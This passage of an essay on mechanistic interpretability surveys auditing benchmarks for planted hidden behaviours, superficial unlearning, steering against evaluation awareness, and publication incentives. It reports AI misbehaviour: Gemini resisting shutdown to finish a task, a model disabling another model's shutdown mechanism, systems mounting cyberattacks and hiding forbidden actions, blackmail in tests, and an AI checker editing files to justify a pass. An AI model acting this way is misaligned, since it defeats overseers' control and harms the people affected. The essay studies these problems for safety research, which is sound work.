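| The same tools, with another AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
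| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that helped the agent with easier models often made it do worse on models with better defences.

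These numbers depend on the agent using the tool as well as on the tool itself. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, because it rarely called the tool, couldn't distinguish useful evidence from noise, or didn't form a guess from the evidence. The autoencoder tool also showed features from only 50 generic prompts, so it would probably miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

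### Neurons as an auditing aid

Shone and Dunlap ran an audit with a stronger agent, Claude Opus 5.5, and got a more favourable result. They used 68 adapters, which are small sets of changes that fine-tuning makes to a model. Five were their own and the rest came from public sources. Of the 68, 58 had a hidden behaviour and ten were clean controls. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the success rates on the 58, each of which the agent audited three times with each set of tools:

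- With the model's outputs alone, the agent succeeded in 40% of audits.
- When it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, it succeeded in 61%.
- With readings from individual neurons as well, it succeeded in 75%.

The fairest estimate of what the neurons added is the rise from 61% to 75%, or about 24 more successes in 174 audits. The previous step also required access to the model's weights, so the full gain from using the weights was 35 percentage points over an agent that only read outputs. That agent did not have AuditBench's best prompting tools and might have done better with them.

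One adapter made a model talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the prompts in the audit mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The agent with neuron readings still identified it all three times. A larger set of prompts might have included 2027, but an auditor has no particular reason to try that year.

The neuron method compares a fine-tuned model with its version before fine-tuning, which suits small planted changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models' behaviour, warns that results on planted flaws can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. In AuditBench, for example, internal tools helped most with models trained on invented documents, and earlier researchers had found that such training can leave traces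 that let simple interpretability methods recover the documents' subject. A tool that detects those traces might fail on a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training.

### When a model seems to have forgotten

Shone and Dunlap also studied a flaw that nobody had planted. Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Developers usually test it with multiple-choice questions, and some of the 23 unlearned models in the study scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

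The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the written-out answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer highest on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. This test needs the model's probabilities but no explanation of its internal parts. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without examining the models' internals. They retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, and accuracy returned to 88% of its original level on other facts that the models could not have inferred from the retraining.

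The neurons helped explain what had happened to the knowledge. With some methods, text about hacking seems to trigger a disruption of the model's internal computation. For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Other methods let the model work out an answer but suppress it near the output. In several models with about 460,000 neurons, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state returned some of the suppressed answers to first place.

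A better test of the outputs could therefore be enough to check whether unlearning has worked, but studying the neurons is more useful for building a method that really removes the knowledge.

### Reading what the model wrote

Researchers trained in interpretability have sometimes solved a problem without using the field's tools. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team investigated this in 2025, using Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting.

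The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it learned that the next request would shut the machine down, so complying with the shutdown meant abandoning the task. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Whenever it was warned in advance but didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. This suggested that the model was unsure which instruction took priority, which the researchers could test by changing the instructions.

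| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one after its deletion | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. The 7% makes the behaviour look worse than it was, because the researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to submit early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions. However, the effect of clarifying the instructions depends on the wording. Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, and *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance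 in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that across 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, behaviour depended on the instruction's strength, clarity and position.

A reader objected that the model might still reason that shutdown would interfere with its goals, and that a clear instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency to avoid it, and that the experiment gives no evidence of a general tendency. Changing the prompt can show what stops the behaviour, but it can't easily show what a model would do without the right instruction. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism, although the prompts did not stress completing a task.

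This approach also depends on models writing down the reasons for what they do. Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of their reasoning, the simple method that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro will explain less.

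### Known and unknown targets

Mechanistic interpretability tools have less of an advantage when researchers already know what they are looking for. If researchers can describe a target, they can usually collect examples and train a probe, or change the prompt and see what happens. A probe learns only to detect that target, whereas an autoencoder learns to reproduce all the activations and may represent the target poorly.

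Tools that need no examples are more useful for suggesting what to look for. The question-mark feature and the adapter triggered by 2027 both illustrate this. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found faulty training data in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 after descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian.

The pattern has exceptions. In AuditBench, the agent didn't know what it was looking for either, and it did best with many varied prompts. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers knew they were looking for evaluation awareness but still used internal steering to find out how the model would behave without that awareness.

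The evidence is also weakest where interpretability tools look most useful. AuditBench and the adapter audit have proper baselines, but researchers planted most or all of the flaws. The problems in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 arose naturally, but nobody has reported giving a second team the same time and access to look for them without interpretability tools.

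## What rewards clean stories?

Researchers might favour small models and tidy tasks because the results are easier to publish, or because the work is cheaper and easier. The published papers would look much the same either way, so what researchers wrote about choosing their tasks and the reviews they received are better evidence.

### Picking a task that will work

In *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*, a companion post to their paper, Wang and colleagues called their work on indirect object identification (IOI) "streetlight interpretability". They wrote that researchers pick tasks they expect to succeed on, "creating selection pressure for easy-to-interpret behaviors". They added that IOI probably isn't representative of how hard interpretability is in general, or of the behaviours people most want to understand.

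Before the paper came out, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they did the work, had also asked the public to suggest more behaviours to study and published its criteria. An ideal task would be common in GPT-2's training text and follow a simple rule, preferably one that a Python function could apply. GPT-2 small also had to be able to do it. Redwood described this model as "frankly not that good at most things", but was only moderately interested in tasks that needed a bigger one. Its examples included acronyms, email addresses and subject-verb agreement.

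Casper worried about teams trying many tasks and writing up the tidiest. Redwood instead ruled out messy tasks before the search began. It said it did this because of what its methods could handle, since matched prompts are easy to generate when a task follows a rule. There is therefore good documentation of the selection, but not of a publication motive for it.

### What the reviewers wrote

The IOI paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference that makes its reviews public. A researcher who helped answer the reviewers described some of their feedback in a comment under the companion post. One reviewer noticed that the paper defined the task incorrectly and questioned how it averaged logit differences. The program chairs asked for "a stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and for changes to overstated claims. The experience improved the researcher's opinion of peer review.

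In this case, the reviewers and chairs objected to a story that was too clean. But the paper was a success, so its reviews can't show how reviewers treat a partial account of a messy behaviour, or how many such accounts researchers never submit.

One of the paper's authors also tested the same circuit with causal scrubbing, but the results appeared only in a comment under the post, not in the paper. Causal scrubbing is a stricter Redwood method, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. The circuit kept an average of 50% of the original logit difference, and only 22% in a version that preserved just the direct interactions between its heads, though results varied widely between sentences. People usually quote the 87% from the paper's own test.

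### Results without a paper

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that replications, partial results and failed attempts often end up in forum comments, chat servers and private messages because they may not be enough for a paper. Researchers with deadlines for new papers also gain little prestige from what Lan and colleagues call "cleaning work".

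Lan and colleagues' main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly. This is good evidence that a convincing but incomplete explanation can pass peer review. It is weaker evidence about incentives, and Lan and colleagues do not count unpublished results.

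Other recent papers make the incentive argument plausible but don't test it on circuit research. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) proposes that machine learning careers favour discrete, citable contributions, but it is about position papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a model in which selection by publication spreads weak research methods even if nobody cheats. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), leaving failures unpublished used to be rational because finding someone else's failed attempt took more effort than repeating it.

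Workshop organisers have tried to make room for such results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, the call for the field's first academic workshop, invited negative results. The 2025 workshop accepted four-page papers, and the 2026 workshop welcomed work at any stage. A call on the website of the ACL, the main association for language-processing research, offers a separate peer-reviewed track for reproducing established interpretability results.

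Formal publication can be more demanding. The *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, requires papers in its proceedings to report "completed, original, and unpublished research". A negative result can meet that standard, but a partial explanation of a messy behaviour probably can't. The 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop would accept the partial explanation but publishes no proceedings, so the researcher may get less credit. The calls show only what organisers say they will accept, which may differ from what researchers submit and reviewers approve.

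### Checking the code as well as the story

Reviewers of a circuit paper mostly judge the written account, because running the code takes time. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that does both. They tested it on mechanistic interpretability because the field makes concrete claims that someone can check by repeating an experiment. The system works as follows:

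1. Check whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree with one another.
2. Run the code, then have an AI agent repeat the experiment without seeing the original report.
3. Have another agent compare the new results with the old ones.
4. Test whether the finding holds for a new model or a new example, with up to three attempts.

People wrote only ten of the 30 research projects in the sample, and an AI research agent produced the other 20. Ten of the agent's projects tried to replicate known results, such as the IOI circuit, and ten studied open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The researchers ran the system three times on each project and counted a check as passed only if it passed in all three runs.

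More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures overstate the problems, because a missing software package or a repeated block of code was enough to fail a check. On average, the human projects passed 79% of the checks, and the two groups of AI projects passed 75% and 76%. None of the AI projects reported statistical uncertainty adequately, compared with six of the ten human projects. One human project lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper, and another included a notebook file that would not open.

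Three authors also checked the projects by hand, one person per project. They found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these and 51 others, and it agreed with the human judgements more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% when the system could not run the code. The system's faults included a tendency to avoid negative verdicts, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

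The study shows that running a paper's code can reveal problems that reading the paper misses. Checking a human project by hand took an average of 3.35 hours, which may be one reason reviewers miss these problems. The researchers chose the ten human projects themselves, so the results can't give a failure rate for the field. The study also didn't test whether incentives caused the failures.

One of the AI projects complicates the incentive argument, because an AI agent has no career to protect. The agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" its explanation of IOI, although its circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents repeat conclusions memorised from published work. If so, one clean story could lead to others without any reward for the author.

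### What is cheap and ready to use

GPT-2 small fits on a laptop, but the largest open models need a cluster of processors. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that size also makes the programming harder. Researchers usually write an experiment into the code that runs one particular model. If that model is split across many machines, they also have to manage the split, and another group must recreate the whole setup to repeat the work.

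For closed models, more money doesn't solve the problem, because outsiders can't get the activations that a patching experiment needs.

Software and teaching materials also lead newcomers to the standard examples. Wang and colleagues released their code and a notebook that reproduces their key results. They recommended EasyTransformer, a software library by Neel Nanda, and advertised a Redwood training programme for people who wanted to do similar work. Nanda made a teaching video about the paper, *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. Neuronpedia offers ready-made sets of sparse autoencoder features for GPT-2 small, so students can study them without training an autoencoder themselves.

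*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list of projects based on a series by Nanda, starts with neurons in one-layer language models. Its section on language models trained on real text, *Circuits in the Wild*, suggests looking for the IOI circuit in retrained versions of GPT-2, a project where a newcomer could "near exactly copy Redwood's code". For models trained on computer code, it says algorithmic tasks should be easiest.

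Some short projects have become standard examples. Bai and colleagues asked their agent to replicate ten known results, including a circuit for gendered pronouns that came from a hackathon and one for balanced brackets that came from a training course. A student with a few weeks and one computer would have good reason to choose such a task even if journals and conferences didn't favor it. The hackathon and course materials are well documented, but nobody has counted how many papers grew out of them.

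### Judging without an agreed score

Interpretability researchers have no standard measure of how well they understand a network, whereas teams that build image classifiers can report accuracy on a standard test. A circuit's faithfulness score can change greatly with the testing method. Reviewers therefore have to rely partly on whether an explanation is convincing, which favors complete accounts of small circuits because a reader can follow them from input to output. How much this affects reviewers' decisions is conjecture.

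Shared benchmarks reduce the problem. In its *Shared Task*, BlackboxNLP invited researchers to submit methods to a public leaderboard based on the MIB benchmark. Researchers can then earn credit for how well a method scores, as well as for a clean story, although the benchmark's tasks still have short answers.

Much of the research on the internals of frontier models appears on the companies' own websites, where no conference reviewer can reject it or insist on changes. Anthropic did invite outside commentaries on its global workspace paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer accepted the main scientific claim but was unconvinced by some of the details.

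Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. If it first works out "France" and then "Paris", swapping the representation of "France" in the middle layers should have more effect than swapping "Paris". Anthropic found this pattern, but when the reviewer tried the experiment on an open Qwen model, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. It remains possible that on those prompts the model does something simpler and combines a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital.

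An invited reviewer can tell readers about such problems but can't hold the paper back. A company might also favour clean stories because it wants to appear to understand its products, though this is speculation. Publishing on a website, however, leaves room to report failures because there is no page limit. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, estimated how often their attribution graphs had failed to give satisfying insight.

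### Rewards for untidy results

Negative results can attract plenty of attention when they concern a famous method or claim. Google DeepMind's disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders are among the best-known work on the method, and interpretability researchers themselves published most of the evidence against the IOI circuit's original scores. A failed search for a circuit that nobody had heard of would probably interest fewer people.

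The untidy parts of a successful paper can also impress readers. One commenter on the IOI post, citing the backup name movers as an example, most admired how the researchers repeatedly formed a plausible hypothesis, found a subtle flaw in it and improved it.

A preference for clear, small results is also partly a preference for good evidence. Reviewers can judge more reliably whether a paper supports its claims when those claims are narrow and concern a small circuit. A partial account of deception in a large model might be more important, but it might also be wrong in ways that neither the reviewer nor the author could detect. If reviewers rewarded importance alone, they would accept more papers with such mistakes.

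Researchers now also face pressure in the other direction, to show that their work is useful. *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science?* describes a panel at a 2025 workshop being asked how to interest outsiders who often consider the research not that useful. In the same year, Potts wrote that people in the field were used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. But rewarding usefulness would also select for certain results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers must beat simpler methods on safety tasks, the work that survives will be whatever does so, whether or not it produces understanding.

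### Telling incentive from convenience

The two explanations predict different things in at least four situations.

| Situation | If convenience is the main cause | If publication is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Large models become cheap to study | Researchers try harder tasks as well as larger models | Researchers use larger models but keep the tidy tasks |
| Someone follows every project from a training programme | Messy projects end because the methods fail | Messy projects produce results that never become papers |
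| Reviewers see equally good evidence for a complete small circuit and a partial account of a messy behaviour | Both get similar scores | The complete circuit gets a higher score |
| Researchers don't need publications for their careers | They choose the same tasks as everyone else | They choose messier tasks |

There is some evidence on the first situation. Researchers now search for circuits in models with several billion parameters, but often still use IOI and simple arithmetic. This fits the publication explanation but doesn't rule out convenience, because messy tasks are still hard to analyse with current methods, even in models that need little compute. For the last situation, Redwood's call points more towards convenience, since Redwood is outside academia and chose tidy tasks for technical reasons.

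The third situation calls for an experiment that gives each reviewer one version or the other at random. A 2016 study cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* set a partial precedent by randomly assigning evaluators to research proposals.

The second needs a list of projects drawn up before anyone knows how they will turn out. Psychologists have something similar in registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison that found an excess of positive results in the ordinary psychology literature. For circuits, Redwood's call could be a starting point because it named candidate tasks in advance. Acronyms and IOI led to published circuits, and someone could ask the people who tried the other tasks what they found and why they stopped.

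## Should targets be chosen by risk or by tractability?

Interpretability researchers can choose their next targets more deliberately. They could start from a danger and look for something in today's models that resembles it, or start with a system simple enough to explain completely and work up from there. Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published a defence of each approach in the same week of December 2025. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a move towards starting from dangers.

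### Starting from the danger

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the team had given this up. It now looks for problems whose solution would help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, to turn out well. A project with a definite aim goes through these steps:

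1. Explain how the work could make advanced AI safer.
2. Choose a stepping-stone goal along the way, which the team calls a North Star. It usually concerns future models, so nobody can test it directly yet.
3. Choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal.
4. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. Develop a new method only if these fail.
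5. Keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without getting closer to the goal, and change the task if necessary.

One project the team supervised began with a worry about misleading cues in training data. For example, a capable model might detect hints that it is in training, and developers might have no realistic way to remove them. As a proxy task, the researchers tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they found that removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations worked.

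The team came to rely on proxy tasks after its work on sparse autoencoders. It had found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would make possible. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, but learned more once the team asked what autoencoders could do, including whether they could beat a linear probe.

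The procedure lets researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time. A researcher picks a promising setting, explores it freely for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then looks for an objective test of what they found. If there isn't one, they move on or extend the period once.

Two researchers followed roughly this path when they compared a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing, with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed sharply at only a few tokens, mostly at the start of sentences such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" themselves, the base model carried on fairly well, so they suspected that it could already backtrack but was bad at picking when to do so. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the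 reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers thought of the test only after forming the hypothesis, which the procedure allows.

The team's list of "robustly useful" settings for exploration includes reasoning models and real cases of deception. It leaves out toy models, GPT-2 small and models deliberately trained to misbehave. The team considers these so artificial and so far from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that appear nowhere else. The team doesn't rule out projects on such models, but it expects them to have a more convincing goal and proxy task. It even recommends deliberately trained models for some focused projects, because researchers know the right answer in those cases.

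The evidence on transfer only partly supports this exclusion. Types of attention head and patching methods carry over to other models, although exact lists of heads don't. Someone exploring GPT-2 small would probably learn something general, but would have to check a larger model to know which part was general.

### Anthropic's change of direction

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described Anthropic's research as laying a foundation, with superposition as the main problem to solve. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly worked on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now puts more effort into research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

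One of Lindsey's reasons is that there are now real incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation drove its decision, and interpretability is a natural way to investigate both.

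Another reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which may make them harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

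These are good reasons to want interpretability tools, but they don't show that the tools will work. A company that urgently needs to know why its model attacked someone's computer may still get an unreliable answer. Anthropic's choice is also a weak guide for outsiders because its researchers can study unreleased models and the company's own incidents. Google DeepMind's team has similar advantages but thinks its approach suits outsiders too, since simple methods usually need less computing power.

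Lindsey's team at Anthropic still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, though it no longer insists on describing everything in terms of small components.

### Starting where a full answer is possible

It is hard to check whether an interpretability method has found the true mechanism behind a frontier model's behaviour, because nobody knows what that mechanism is. Researchers can check a method more easily on a small network, where they can build in a known mechanism, test every possible input, or retrain the network hundreds of times.

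Much of what researchers know about the faults of their methods comes from very small networks, including the three-neuron example of a misleading patch and the XOR networks with many perfect circuits. The same faults could mislead people who study frontier models, yet Google DeepMind's team left this kind of network off its list.

Biologists have long chosen subjects that are easy to study. Mendel found rules of inheritance in peas, where he could control each cross and count the results. Medical researchers test drugs on mice, although many drugs that cure mice fail in people. Success in mice justifies a trial in people. Similarly, finding a circuit in a small transformer justifies a claim about that transformer and a search for the circuit in a larger one. But medicine has an established process for moving from mice to people, while only a few interpretability studies have followed the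 same mechanism from small models to large ones.

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, wants to use small models for more than testing methods. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues, speaking for himself and not OpenAI, that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. He compares less ambitious approaches to debugging a program by printing a few values and guessing from them. Each run reveals little, and the guesses may add up to a misleading picture. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing as it runs and may expose several false assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to help most when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, as it would if the model were scheming.

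Gao's other main argument is about future systems. He thinks AGI will probably look very different from current models, so he values knowledge that would still apply to it. A developer who gets a model to behave by trial and error has no idea when the fix will fail. Knowing why the fix works gives the developer a better chance of predicting which changes to the model would break it.

Gao also rejects the idea that this kind of research has no way to measure its progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those predicted from its description and see whether the model still performs well. They can also test a circuit with causal scrubbing, and the IOI circuit did much worse on this than on its original test. According to Gao, every current method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so researchers use weaker measures and should gradually move to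 stronger ones. He accepts that this creates an incentive problem, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an earlier circuit.

Gao cites his team's sparse models as evidence of progress. They use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours roughly as complex as the one the IOI circuit handles, which takes many heads of 64 channels each. The comparison favours the newer work, because his team trained its models to be easy to read, while the IOI circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which was not trained that way. Gao acknowledges the difference but expects researchers can extend the method to existing models, perhaps by tying a sparse model to an ordinary one on a narrow range of text.

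He hopes to get from there to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, and then to use what he learns to build an interpretable GPT-2. Interpreting small models would then be a step towards interpreting large ones, even if the original method never worked on frontier models. This is still only a hope, and the doubts that the replication raised about some of the extracted circuits apply to it too.

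### Does good science need a plan?

Google DeepMind's procedure starts with the question of how a project could make AI safer. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this way of thinking steers people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before they had their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. He thinks breakthroughs more often come from open-ended curiosity and a wish to find deep truths.

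Ngo wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would show in advance that an AI system is safe. He criticized other parts of AI safety most harshly, because he thought they weren't even trying to solve the central problem. He called pragmatic interpretability more principled than those. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Nanda doesn't expect any one thing to "solve" alignment, but thinks incremental work can greatly reduce the risk.

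The examples of Newton and Darwin show that great discoveries don't require a plan for using them, but like the famous toy problems that led to advances, they don't show how often the strategy works. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the danger. Ngo's argument also isn't quite a case for tractability, since curiosity might lead a researcher to a very hard problem, and an easy problem might teach nobody anything.

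Long-term theoretical work can also have a plan. Michael Winer works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers want to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the process they hope for:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use this structure to improve an estimator, a procedure that works out the model's behaviour from its internal computation.
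3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to lower that probability.

Ordinary testing struggles with rare failures. If a model fails on one input in 10 million, the chance that a million random tests all miss the failure is

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

An estimator that works from the mechanism wouldn't require any observed failures. Winer reports that ideas about such estimators have led to concrete technical problems to work on, and that progress on these has clarified the overall plan and led to more progress. The work aims at safety, as Google DeepMind's team would want, but it is foundational, and finding out whether it is useful could take far longer than two weeks.

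### How each approach can fail

Researchers who use proxy tasks can end up optimising the measure instead of the goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test made up of such cases and still miss every strategic lie. The paper recommends looking for such gaps regularly, but researchers can only look for the ones they think of.

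The damage is greater if developers train a model against the detector, because the model may learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour. A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become, and hopes that deeper understanding would let developers fix the cause of a problem instead. ARC's plan would face a similar problem, since its last step trains the model against an estimate that might be wrong.

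Research on small circuits also optimises measures that can mislead. One search optimised accuracy and size, and found a circuit for a nonsense task that no model had learned. Researchers can often detect such a failure in a small network by comparing the circuit with the full model on new inputs, but they have no such check on a lie detector for future models until those models exist.

Future risks may also differ from today's. Google DeepMind's team replies that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, and that researchers who study the newest models can adapt as those models change. The team admits that its work would be less useful if AGI turned out to be wildly different, but says the same is true of nearly all experimental safety research. Much existing work on mechanisms wouldn't transfer to such an AGI either.

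Evaluation awareness shows why the choice of target has to keep changing. Researchers had discussed it for years, but the team says nobody had observed more than minor signs that it affected behaviour before 2025. A researcher who chose targets by risk in 2022 could have named it but would have had no model to study it in. The team usually advises waiting in such cases, and it gives the same advice today about models that might reason in vectors instead of words. It considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but is too unsure what they will look like to study the problem productively.

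Curiosity-driven research can go on for years without a check. Casper made this complaint about circuits in 2023, and it is the team's reason for time limits. But a strict limit would have drawbacks too. The team's main example of good practice, the steering experiments that exposed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, began when researchers at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, not with a proxy task. Another group that Lindsey supervised spent a month or two asking "What is the Assistant?" before it found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's usual character. Only then did it have something to test, such as whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak.

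Google DeepMind's team accepts both examples, but attributes the success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there are many easy discoveries. This is plausible, but it makes Sonnet 4.5 weaker evidence for the full procedure. The case supports choosing an important setting, using simple methods and finding an objective test by the end, but not choosing the test first.

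### Evaluation awareness, from goal to test

Suppose a team's safety goal is to know how future models will behave when they don't think anyone is testing them. Its stepping-stone goal is to stop models from acting differently in tests. Its proxy task is to find a current model that clearly does act differently in tests and remove the difference.

A simple method is to collect activations on prompts where the model is being tested and on prompts where it is in real use, take the difference between the averages, and subtract it:

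$$v = \bar h_{\text{test}} - \bar h_{\text{real use}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a probe that uses the same kind of difference. In one of its pairs, both prompts ask the model whether it knows it is undergoing an evaluation, and they differ only in whether the answer begins with option A, "yes", or option B, "no". This keeps the topic constant. But if "yes" were always option A, $v$ would also contain the difference between the two letters, so researchers who rely on such pairs need to vary the order.

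A less obvious mixture could ruin the experiment. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for suspicion of a test and one for caution. The average is (4, 3) on the test prompts and (1, 2) on the others, so the difference, $v$, is (3, 1). Subtracting $v$ from (4, 3) gives (1, 2), which removes suspicion but also some caution. If the model was more cautious *because* it suspected a test, the team wanted to remove that extra caution. If the test prompts simply involved more dangerous subjects, the steered model is now less careful than it would be in real use, and its bad behaviour is a side effect of the steering. Google DeepMind's team raises a similar possibility for Sonnet 4.5, that the vector contained concepts related to misbehaviour. The team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check.

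The success criterion therefore has to cover more than tests. Let $m_{\text{test}}$ be how often the model misbehaves in obvious tests, and $m_{\text{real}}$ how often it does so in similar situations that it takes to be real. If primes mark the rates after steering, the team wants

$$m'_{\text{test}} \approx m_{\text{real}} \quad \text{and} \quad m'_{\text{real}} \approx m_{\text{real}}.$$

The first condition requires steering to reveal the model's normal behaviour, and the second requires it not to create new misbehaviour. The team could check both in a model that researchers had trained to misbehave at a known rate except when it recognises a test. Here are some invented results:

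| Steering | Misbehaviour in obvious tests | Misbehaviour when it seems real | Does the model mention being tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | Often |
| Vector A | 18% | 20% | Never |
| Vector B | 25% | 45% | Never |
| Vector C | 0% | 20% | Never |

Vector A works. Vector B looks even better if you see only the tests, but it makes the model worse everywhere. Vector C stops the model from talking about tests without changing what it does.

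Like vector C, several of the vectors that researchers tried on Sonnet 4.5 fully suppressed the model's statements about being tested but did not lead to blackmail. In the invented model, the team knows that this is a failure. Nobody knew the true $m_{\text{real}}$ for Sonnet 4.5, so the same result could also have meant that the model wouldn't blackmail anyone in real use.

Trying vectors until one produces misbehaviour would select for vectors like B, and Google DeepMind's team warns against optimising for the misbehaviour rate. It is safer to choose the vector that best suppresses awareness, and to measure misbehaviour only after fixing that choice. The team would also need a measure of awareness that doesn't depend on what the model says.

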